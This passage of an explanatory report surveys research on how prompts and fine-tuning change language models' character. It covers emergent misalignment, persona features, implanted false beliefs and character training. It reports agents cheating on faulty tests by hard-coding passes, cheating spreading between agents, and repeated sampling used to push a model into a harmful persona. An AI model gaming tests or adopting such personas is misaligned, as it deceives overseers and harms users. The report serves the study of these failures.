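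Other studies give an idea of how often models change their answers when nothing in the context changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put nearly 3,000 everyday moral disputes from Reddit to four models. With nothing changed, the models disagreed with their own earlier verdicts 4% to 13% of the time. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice, and chose a different party the second time in 15% of cases.

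Models' answers vary more when the answer scale is finer. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), researchers asked models each medical-ethics question ten times, with five or seven possible answers. A typical model gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question.

These tasks differ from Geng's, so one rate can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, four of the six models had switching rates of only 7% to 14% after reading, which could be mostly noise. Gemini's behaviour changed on 23% to 33% of tasks after every one of the 14 works, whichever side the work was on. Because that rate hardly depended on the text, the changes look more like ordinary inconsistency than persuasion.

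Noise can't explain the largest effects. Grok 4's answers moved towards the politics of what it had read, and random switching would not have produced such a large shift in one direction. GPT-5's rates of 55% to 73% in the arguments are also far above any of these background rates.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that includes the missing control. The researchers asked a question five times in separate conversations and compared the variation with the change over five turns of a single conversation. They used only 15 questions per model in the single-conversation condition, too few for firm conclusions, but larger studies could use the same design.

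The switching rates also can't be compared with the human results on persuasion, which mostly record movement along a scale. If a model's agreement with a policy falls from 52 to 48 out of 100, it has switched sides, although its view has barely changed. A drop from 95 to 55 is ten times as large but doesn't count as a switch.

Geng and colleagues also collected ratings from 0 to 100, and the size of the effect depends heavily on which measure is used. After reading Marx, Grok 4 switched sides on 27.5% of the questions, but its average rating moved by only 0.1 points. After *The Conservative Mind*, a history of conservative thought by Russell Kirk, it switched sides on 47% and its average rating moved by 55 points. By switched answers alone, Kirk's book had less than twice the effect of Marx's.

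A quarter of conspiracy believers ended up unsure or unconvinced after three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which is the closest human figure to a switching rate. GPT-5's switching rate after a debate was 55%, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The believers already held a view they cared about, while the researchers had picked GPT-5's questions because models disagreed on them. A fair comparison would put the same questions and arguments to people and models, use the same scale, and include a control group for each.

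### Described life events

A few lines of description can change a model's questionnaire answers more than a real event changes a person's. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems (software that lets a model plan and act in several steps) before and after telling them about a situation. The situations combined six places, such as a bar or a workplace, with six life events, such as marriage, divorce or losing a job.

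After a prompt described a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales that go up to 60. In people, major life events usually have small average effects on the Big Five. Yu and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction of human change right but exaggerate its size.

But their prompt told the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and added that the place and event might influence its thoughts. A model that follows instructions will then answer as a person going through a divorce might. The change shows that the model can play the part, but it is weak evidence of whether its default character would change if a user mentioned a divorce in passing. The people in the human studies had gone through the event, and nobody had told them to let it affect their answers.

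Some of the numbers also look wrong. In one table, Claude Sonnet 4's changes are about 1.3 to 1.5 times the human ones, and GPT-OSS-120B's are about 1.5 to 1.9 times. For each model, the multiple for a given trait is nearly the same whatever the event. The same table shows Claude's neuroticism falling slightly after a divorce, while the text reports a rise of more than 14 points. The figures for these two models are therefore weak evidence.

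The results for the two agent systems are also doubtful. Yu and colleagues found that one of them, AutoGen, was the least stable of everything they tested. *Exploring Personality Trait Change of LLM-Based AI Systems*, Ma and Wang's paper on an earlier version of the project, had listed AutoGen among the systems whose traits hardly changed.

If a model drifted gradually during a long conversation without being told to play a part, that would be better evidence that its default character is unstable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports such drift in three open models, mostly in conversations that were about philosophy or resembled therapy. The models stayed close to their default persona in conversations about coding.

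### Cheating that spreads between agents

A coding task can still change a model's conduct when the text in the window includes someone else's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each of which was one session of a model working on a task with tools. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and no correct program could pass it.

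The instructions forbade workarounds, such as code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report that the test was faulty.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

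Models differed widely. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with no accepted cheat in the record and 86% of the time with one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Training can therefore make a large difference to how much a model picks up from its context, although this result comes from one Anthropic model on one kind of task.

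The results roughly fit the idea that each example acts as evidence, with later examples adding less. In log odds, the first accepted cheat moved GPT-4.1 by about 4.1, and two more together added only about 0.9. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were about 1.9 and 0.4. A single example can be enough here because cheating was already more likely than a psychopathic persona is in a well-trained assistant.

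However, besides suggesting what kind of agent was at work, the examples showed a method that passed the test, and the word "accepted" seemed to imply permission. Even without an example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Many of the agents may have inferred which rules applied without becoming less honest in general.

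Some of the effect carried over to other work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty team record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The first group had no new example to copy, though the old one was still in their context window.

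Cheating could also spread when no work was labelled as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Text could also push agents back towards honesty. In one experiment without acceptance labels, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

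### When the conversation ends

Text in the context window doesn't change the weights, so each new conversation starts from the same prior odds. In another of Vaid's experiments, fresh agents took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. They cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat. Temkit likewise recommends a fresh context for each item as the simplest way to keep earlier verdicts from influencing later ones.

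A model's answers can be fairly steady across conversations for weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports how several models rated presidential actions when asked repeatedly. For most of the models, ratings given 25 days apart differed less than ratings from different models on the same day.

People can stay changed after the influence that changed them ends. Two months after a short conversation, the conspiracy believers still doubted their theories more than they had before it, and some of the prisoners who had rejected their captors' ideas were still troubled by guilt years later. A model's change ends when the text that caused it leaves the context window, unless a chatbot loads saved notes or transcripts into later conversations. Vaid's result suggests that short notes carry over less than a full transcript, but it comes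 from a single kind of task.

The reset also helps anyone who wants to change the model. If an argument fails, they can open a new conversation and try again on a model that has no memory of the first attempt. They can also go back to the last point where the conversation was going well, change one sentence and continue from there. A person would remember the failed argument, and may be more suspicious next time, prepare a reply or warn their friends.

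Even a small chance of success matters when someone can try repeatedly. In the worked example with b = −6, nine examples give the persona a probability of 4.7%. Someone who generates 50 separate replies from the same context window has about a 91% chance of getting at least one reply in the persona's voice. A model can therefore be stable on average and still be easy to push into one bad reply, which may be enough to cause harm if the request is dangerous.

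Developers can use restarts too, by running thousands of attempts before release and training the model to resist the ones that work. A company that serves a model over the internet can also watch for accounts that keep trying slight variations of the same request. It can't do this when people download the weights and run the model themselves. These users can try as often as their computers allow, and they can change the weights.

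## How much fine-tuning does it take to change a model's character?

Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand examples of one bad behavior can change how it behaves on other subjects. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave harmful or malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming 20% of the time. Many other models hardly changed after similar training, and in one experiment, training on fewer than 200 good examples removed nearly all of the damage. But because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, its effects are present from the start of every new conversation.

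### How fine-tuning works

A typical training example is a question paired with the reply that the trainer wants. The computer runs the text through the model and reads off the probability that the model gave to each word of that reply. The loss for a word is the negative logarithm of its probability. A word with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, one with 50% has a loss of 0.7, and a certain word has a loss of zero. For a whole dataset:

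L(θ) = −average of log p(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the question and y for the wanted reply. The computer then works out, for every weight, how much a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss. Together these slopes form the gradient, and each weight moves a little way downhill:

new θ = θ − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. A step usually averages over a batch of examples, and it doesn't check whether the wanted replies are true or kind. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained on 5,400 examples in batches of 128, so the whole run took 43 steps.

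Changing every weight of a large model requires a lot of computer memory. Most of the experiments below instead use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and add a small correction. Suppose that one of the model's grids of numbers, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The trainer adds the product of two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096):

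new W = W + s × BA

The scaling factor s is fixed in advance. B and A contain 65,536 numbers each, so the trainer adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the size of W. The adapter's rank is 16, and a higher rank allows a more complicated correction. Anyone who keeps the original weights can delete the adapter and get the old model back exactly.

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can keep the model's weights hidden from customers and inspect the examples they upload. People who download a model's weights can train it on anything without oversight. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which small fine-tunes weakened models' safeguards, even when the training data was not malicious.

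### Changing a trait on purpose

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily change a trait more than a good prompt does. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to raise each Big Five trait in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They prompted the models with example replies for all five traits and asked for one of the traits. To fine-tune the models, they trained a separate rank-64 adapter for each trait. They also tried activation steering on Gemma.

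The table shows how much each method raised the rate at which a classifier recognised the intended trait, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompting | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Gemma, steering | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
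| Llama, prompting | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning had the highest average on both models, but only because of agreeableness. On the other four traits, prompting did slightly better on average. Openness hardly rose with any method, probably because the models already sounded open.

Handa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that fine-tuning reduces a model's abilities more than prompting does. On a broad knowledge test, Gemma's score fell by about seven percentage points on average with either method, and Llama's fell by one or two. But Gemma's scores on practical assistant tasks rose with prompting and fell with fine-tuning. Steering did the most damage, lowering Gemma's score on the knowledge test by up to 45 points.

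The classifier and the training examples came from the same earlier project, so a model could score well by copying the style of those examples. Even so, a few examples in the context window seem to produce about as pronounced a personality as fine-tuning does, and the main difference is how long it lasts.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change parts of a model's character that the trainer didn't intend to change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then became deceptive and malicious on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions.

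*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives a fuller account. Each of the 6,000 training examples was a request for help with code, answered with insecure code and no explanation. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. The researchers also asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers for harm. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. One answer advised a user fed up with her husband to have him killed. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

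These rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original researchers chose the eight questions because they had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models on secure code and on examples of complying with harmful requests, and neither kind became broadly misaligned. They trained others on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned either. Since the code itself was the same, the researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply.

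Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated that comparison on Qwen2.5 14B, an open model, and got a different result. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time, and the versions trained on the same code for teaching purposes did so 4% to 8% of the time. The whole effect is weak in a model of that size, so this doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, but it leaves the role of intention uncertain for smaller models.

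In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect as bad code with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. They also produced it by rewarding a model for wrong answers without giving it examples of them. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They also cite an experiment in which a rank-1 adapter on a single grid of weights was enough to cause misalignment. On a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, that would be 8,192 trained numbers.

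### Which models change, and when

Training on insecure code doesn't reliably make most open models more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein took 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, trained one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code, and compared the two versions on 240 unfinished sentences. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. Larger models changed more, as did models that behaved better before the training.

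The change also came late in training. By step 8, after about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill and showed no significant misalignment. It became misaligned over the remaining 35 steps. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill. The learning rate matters as well as the number of examples. The researchers couldn't stop GPT-4o partway, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the original removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

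Betley and colleagues are more pessimistic about stopping early. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they followed through training, coding skill was still improving after misalignment began, so stopping early would lose some of that skill. Schreiber and Goldstein have broader evidence, but comparing 720 answers per model can miss a small change. Either way, early stopping only helps trainers who want to avoid misalignment.

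Some 2026 models hardly change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models after fine-tuning on several harmful datasets. On its scale of added misalignment, the two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.079 and 0.001, compared with 0.236 for Qwen3-8B. The six older models showed no clear trend with age. All eight also became less coherent, so some of the apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Two models are too few to show that developers have solved the problem.

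### Does bad data change the persona?

The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate malicious characters during pretraining. A careless or hostile speaker is more likely to write insecure code, so one way for fine-tuning to reduce the loss is to make the model more likely to write as such a speaker. The model uses the same representation of the speaker in every context, so its answers about marriage change too.

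In the formula for in-context learning, text in the context window adds evidence for one conversation, while fine-tuning would change b, the log of the prior odds. In the worked example, b = −6 gave the persona a probability of 0.25%. Fine-tuning that raised this to 20% would move b to about −1.4. Two examples in the window would then be enough to switch the model to the persona, compared with 36 before. Nobody has tested the formula on emergently misaligned models, but it suggests that fine-tuning could also make a model's character easier to change with text.

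Researchers have looked for such a persona in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the method records activations while a model shows a trait and while it doesn't, averages each set and subtracts:

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

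Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting such vectors during or after training also changes how much emergent misalignment appears.

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's activations without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separate features, here 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and turned them up or down to see which affected behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect was one they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. It also became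 more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still gave no misaligned answers in tests.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

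Nadaf tested whether the persona is necessary for a narrow bad habit to spread. He gave Qwen2.5 14B identical replies, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and used the differences to find a small set of directions in its activations. Blocking those directions throughout a fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow habit it was being trained on, so the block may have stopped the harmful learning altogether. In that case, we can learn little from the result about how such a habit spreads.

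Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 user prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. A model that was only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting bad advice as code, or bad code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment on average, although the content stayed the same. The direction associated with misalignment after medical training was also almost unrelated to the one after insecure-code training.

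A complete switch from one character to another should show up everywhere, so these results are evidence against one. They are consistent with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning makes a hostile speaker more likely mainly in situations that resemble the training data. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to format them as code. A fine-tuned model can therefore seem unchanged in one test and malicious in another.

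### Undoing the change

Wang and colleagues reversed GPT-4o's misalignment with far less data than they had used to cause it. They retrained the version that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. That makes 140 examples, although the paper says 120 in one place and 200 in another. Afterwards, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. Training on good health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

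Comparing 6,000 with 140 exaggerates the difference, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset, not the smallest number that would have worked. But such a quick recovery suggests that the model still had its default character, and that training only had to make it more likely again.

Rapid recovery may partly reflect the choice of data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the recovered model misaligned again. It isn't clear whether the GPT-4o result has the same weakness.

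### Drift back towards pretraining

Ji and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, one for each dataset. Pulling on the pair stretches the stiff spring a little and the soft one a lot. The size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

pull ∝ size of dataset × change in the model's distance from that dataset

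If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the data used to make the model a safe assistant, a small disturbance should move the model 10,000 times further from the assistant data than from the pretraining data. The derivation behind this prediction treats all the data as one combined training set, but developers train on the datasets one after another.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, one of which was that models resist fine-tuning. To test it, they saved copies of small models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on replies from earlier ones and earlier copies on replies from later ones. The loss was always lower when later copies were trained on earlier replies. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, it was 0.159, compared with 0.202 in the other direction, but some of the other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier replies may also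 just have been easier to predict.

Ji and colleagues also predict that a model with more safety training loses it faster, which they call rebound. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models with more good training started higher, fell faster and ended lower. The fall later slowed, which they interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state. Larger models and models with more pretraining also fell faster at first. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that better-behaved models degraded more fits this pattern.

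*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise describes pretraining as having a much stronger pull than safety training, because it uses far more data. But the weights change only when someone trains the model further, so "drift" here means the effect of that training. Ji's experiments also used models with at most 13 billion parameters. And about 140 examples brought GPT-4o back to its assistant character, which would be odd if pretraining always had the stronger pull. The developer's training may also have a lasting pull, at least in larger models.

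If Ji and colleagues are right, models resist losing the broad range of voices they learned in pretraining. This resistance does little to protect the default character, which developers add afterwards with much less data.

### How firmly models hold implanted beliefs

Fine-tuning can also give a model a false belief that it then defends. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To implant it, they had another model write 40,000 articles, textbook pages and other documents that took the claim for granted, and trained Llama on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

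They compared this with putting the most persuasive of 20 versions of the claim in the prompt, and with directly editing the weights that seemed to store the fact.

The prompted models used the false claim in related tasks, but often dropped it when another model argued against it for four turns. The models trained on documents mostly kept the claim and often argued back. They kept most of their false beliefs even after being told they had just been trained on something false. Giving a trained model more time to reason made little difference. The direct edits mostly failed, because a model might repeat the new fact without applying it to related questions.

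The plausibility of the implanted belief mattered a great deal. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but flagged it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple detectors on a smaller model's activations, and these distinguished most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones.

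Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar gap between prompting and training in Qwen3 8B. When the prompt contained a false fact, the original model usually cited the prompt as its source. They then trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each stated in the prompt, so that it would learn to accept whatever the prompt stated. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on a new false fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9%. But when users pushed back, it gave up the fact more easily than a model trained on that specific fact. Training on a single false fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

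A belief can be firm without having much influence on character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent the emergent misalignment that can follow when a model learns to reward hack, or cheat the system that scores its work. The researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 documents set in a world where people came to see such cheating as helpful for AI safety. If the model had fully absorbed this, learning to cheat should not have suggested to it that it was a bad character, but it still became misaligned. In the GPT-4o experiments, by contrast, a harmless reason for the insecure code did prevent misalignment when the training examples included it. The reason may need to be present while the model learns the behaviour.

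### Surgery or experience?

Brain disease can change a person's values without persuading them of anything. If fine-tuning is more like that than like persuasion, it is unfair to compare a fine-tuned model with a person who resists persuasion. Someone who hears 6,000 pieces of bad advice can reject all of them. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to give the bad advice, and the procedure has no step at which the model can refuse. The trainer can also raise the learning rate, or start again from a saved copy if the result is disappointing.

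On the other hand, training is the only experience that leaves a lasting trace in a model's weights. The default character also came from training, so it would be odd to treat the first few trillion words as education but the next few thousand examples as surgery. Human learning also changes the brain physically, so a change to the weights isn't enough to make fine-tuning comparable to surgery.

The experiments mostly support comparing fine-tuning to experience rather than to surgery or damage. Slocum and colleagues found that editing a fact directly, which is close to surgery, worked much worse than having the model learn from documents. Varied documents also worked better than paraphrases of the same text. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of a misaligned model, and none removed the misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same insecure code had different effects depending on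 why the user in the examples wanted it. The effects of random damage to the weights would not depend on what the examples mean.

But fine-tuning on replies is a strange kind of experience, closer to drilling than to persuasion, because it makes the model more likely to give the bad advice in its training data. The American prisoners in Korea could say what their captors wanted while privately disagreeing, and most later went home to people who had known them before. A fine-tuned model has no old surroundings to return to, and its new behaviour lasts until someone trains it again or restores the old weights.

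Persuasion is therefore a reasonable human comparison for text in the context window, but a poor one for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is more like a long period in which someone else controls everything a person reads and practises, and the person cannot leave. Schein's and Lifton's interviews are about the nearest human evidence, but they are too thin to show whether fine-tuning changes a model more than similar control would change a person.

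## Do models have anything like identity commitments?

People who have committed to a role or a set of values tend to keep acting on it and to prefer company that confirms it. Language models behave in a partly similar way. A character trained into the weights persists under instructions that often break a prompted character, and a model told to play someone else tends to return to its default. However, high prior odds on the default character could explain nearly all of this, and experiments so far can't distinguish that explanation from commitment.

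### Commitment in people

In *Development and Validation of Ego-Identity Status* (1966), the psychologist James Marcia interviewed 86 male college students about their career choice, religion and politics. He wanted to know whether each student had seriously considered alternatives and whether the student had settled on anything. Combining the two answers gives four identity statuses.

| Status | Considered alternatives? | Committed? | Example |
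|---|---|---|---|
| Identity achievement | Yes | Yes | Tried several subjects, then chose medicine |
| Foreclosure | No | Yes | Always meant to be a doctor, like his father |
| Moratorium | Still doing so | Not yet | Can't decide between medicine and law |
| Identity diffusion | Little, if at all | No | Has no plan and isn't looking for one |

A commitment should resist change because other parts of a person's life come to depend on it. A doctor who stopped thinking of herself as one would also lose colleagues, routines and a way of deciding what to do next. But Marcia's study gives little direct evidence for this. He gave the students false feedback about themselves to see whose self-esteem held up best, and the four groups did not clearly differ. He attributed this to an unreliable measure of self-esteem.

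Better evidence comes from research on self-verification, a theory developed by the psychologist William Swann. It holds that people want others to confirm their firmly held views of themselves, even unflattering ones, because they rely on those views to predict how others will treat them. *The Trouble with Change* (Swann, 1997) describes an experiment in which people chose whether to meet someone with a favourable impression of them or someone with an unfavourable one. They preferred the person whose impression matched their view of themselves, even when that view was negative. In more than a dozen replications, people with negative self-views again preferred partners who viewed them unfavourably, or unfavourable feedback.

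In 1992 Swann et al. examined what participants said aloud as they made this choice. One person with low self-esteem liked the praise but chose the critic, who "seems to know more about me". People who had to decide in a hurry were less likely to choose the critic, which suggests that the preference depends on comparing the feedback with how they see themselves.

Other experiments come closer to testing whether people resist change. After feedback that contradicted their self-view, people changed that view less if they had a chance to correct the evaluator. In a laboratory study of couples, Swann and a colleague also gave one partner feedback that contradicted how they saw themselves. The feedback had little effect on people whose partner already saw them as they saw themselves, so resistance to change comes partly from other people.

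The same motive can also help change someone. In another experiment, researchers asked conservatives questions such as why men always make better bosses than women. The premise was too extreme even for staunch conservatives. They argued against it, and their attitudes then became somewhat more liberal.

Self-verification, the wish to have one's self-view confirmed, competes with the wish for praise. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, pooled experiments that compared the two and found that they affect different responses. According to Seih et al.'s (2013) summary, praise made people feel better even if they had a low opinion of themselves, but their cognitive reactions, such as how accurate they thought the feedback was, favoured their existing self-view. When people risked rejection, they seemed to stop seeking confirmation.

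It is less clear that anyone is protecting an identity. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, accepts that people behave this way but offers a simpler explanation. Someone who believes he is dull must also believe that the critic is right and the admirer is wrong. If he wants to learn about himself, he will find the critic more credible, even if he would rather hear praise. Correcting a mistaken evaluator could have the same explanation.

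One finding that Gregg discusses is harder to explain this way. Students with negative self-views were more committed to living with roommates who also viewed them negatively, but only if they were certain of their self-views and thought them important. Gregg's account explains why certainty would matter, but commitment better explains the role of importance, because people can be certain of a belief that doesn't matter to them. So the human evidence reliably shows that people favour confirmation, but leaves open how much of this is commitment and how much is confidence.

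### Training a character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They trained separate versions of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) for each of 11 characters, including humorous, loving and malicious ones.

They first wrote a constitution for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

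Next came preference training. A larger model read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts in its usual way. Training then made the in-character reply more likely relative to the usual one. For each pair of replies, the main part of the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of in-character reply − gain of usual reply))

A reply's gain is how much its log probability has risen since training began, σ is the sigmoid function, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. When the in-character reply's gain reaches 10 and the usual reply's gain reaches −10, the loss falls to 0.13.

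In the last step, each model wrote its own training data. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers then trained each model on the 12,000 texts it had written.

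Maiya and colleagues tested how well the models kept their characters by giving them 500 prompts with added instructions to drop any role and answer as their real selves. A classifier predicted which of the 11 characters had written each reply. Models given a character only through a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context window) often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering worked much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained characters held up best on average.

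This result is better evidence of the models' new default character than of their resistance to pressure. Telling a model to answer as its real self means asking for its default character, which the training had changed. A model trained to be sarcastic could therefore follow the instruction and still be sarcastic.

A second experiment put pressure on the new character by placing an example of the old one in the trained model's context window. The original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model wrote the second after the user said "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the new character in the second reply, where 1 is a perfect score.

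| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference training and self-descriptions | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Training on self-descriptions seems to help a character withstand contrary text. But the models in the bottom row also had more training overall, and 12,000 more examples of any in-character writing might have worked just as well.

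Both experiments tested prompts, so they don't show whether the characters would survive later fine-tuning. The models' original characters offered little protection against character training. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a second model judged from the replies which trait the first had chosen. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. Training on the loving constitution removed most of the differences between their rankings, raising the correlation to 0.87.

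### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic uses a much longer description of character to train its Claude models. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of the model's training, and in January 2026 it published the full document, which is over 35,000 tokens long.

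Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that they want Claude to have "a settled, secure sense of its own identity". Claude's tone can vary, but its values should stay the same whether it is helping with fiction, code or a painful conversation. It can decline to go along if users try to change its character through role-play or persistent pressure, or insist that its true self is different.

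Askell and colleagues also encourage Claude to regard its values as its own. They argue that values someone has examined and endorsed are more robust than values imposed from outside, which tend to be brittle. This is plausible for people but still mostly a hypothesis for models. Maiya and colleagues found a benefit from self-descriptions, but this is weak support because those models described a character they already had and did not weigh it against others.

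In Marcia's terms, a trained character looks most like foreclosure, since someone else chose the values and the model committed to them without exploring alternatives. Askell and colleagues hope for something closer to identity achievement. They invite Claude to question the document, and they collect comments on it from current Claude models. But Anthropic has already trained those models, so their agreement is poor evidence of an independent choice.

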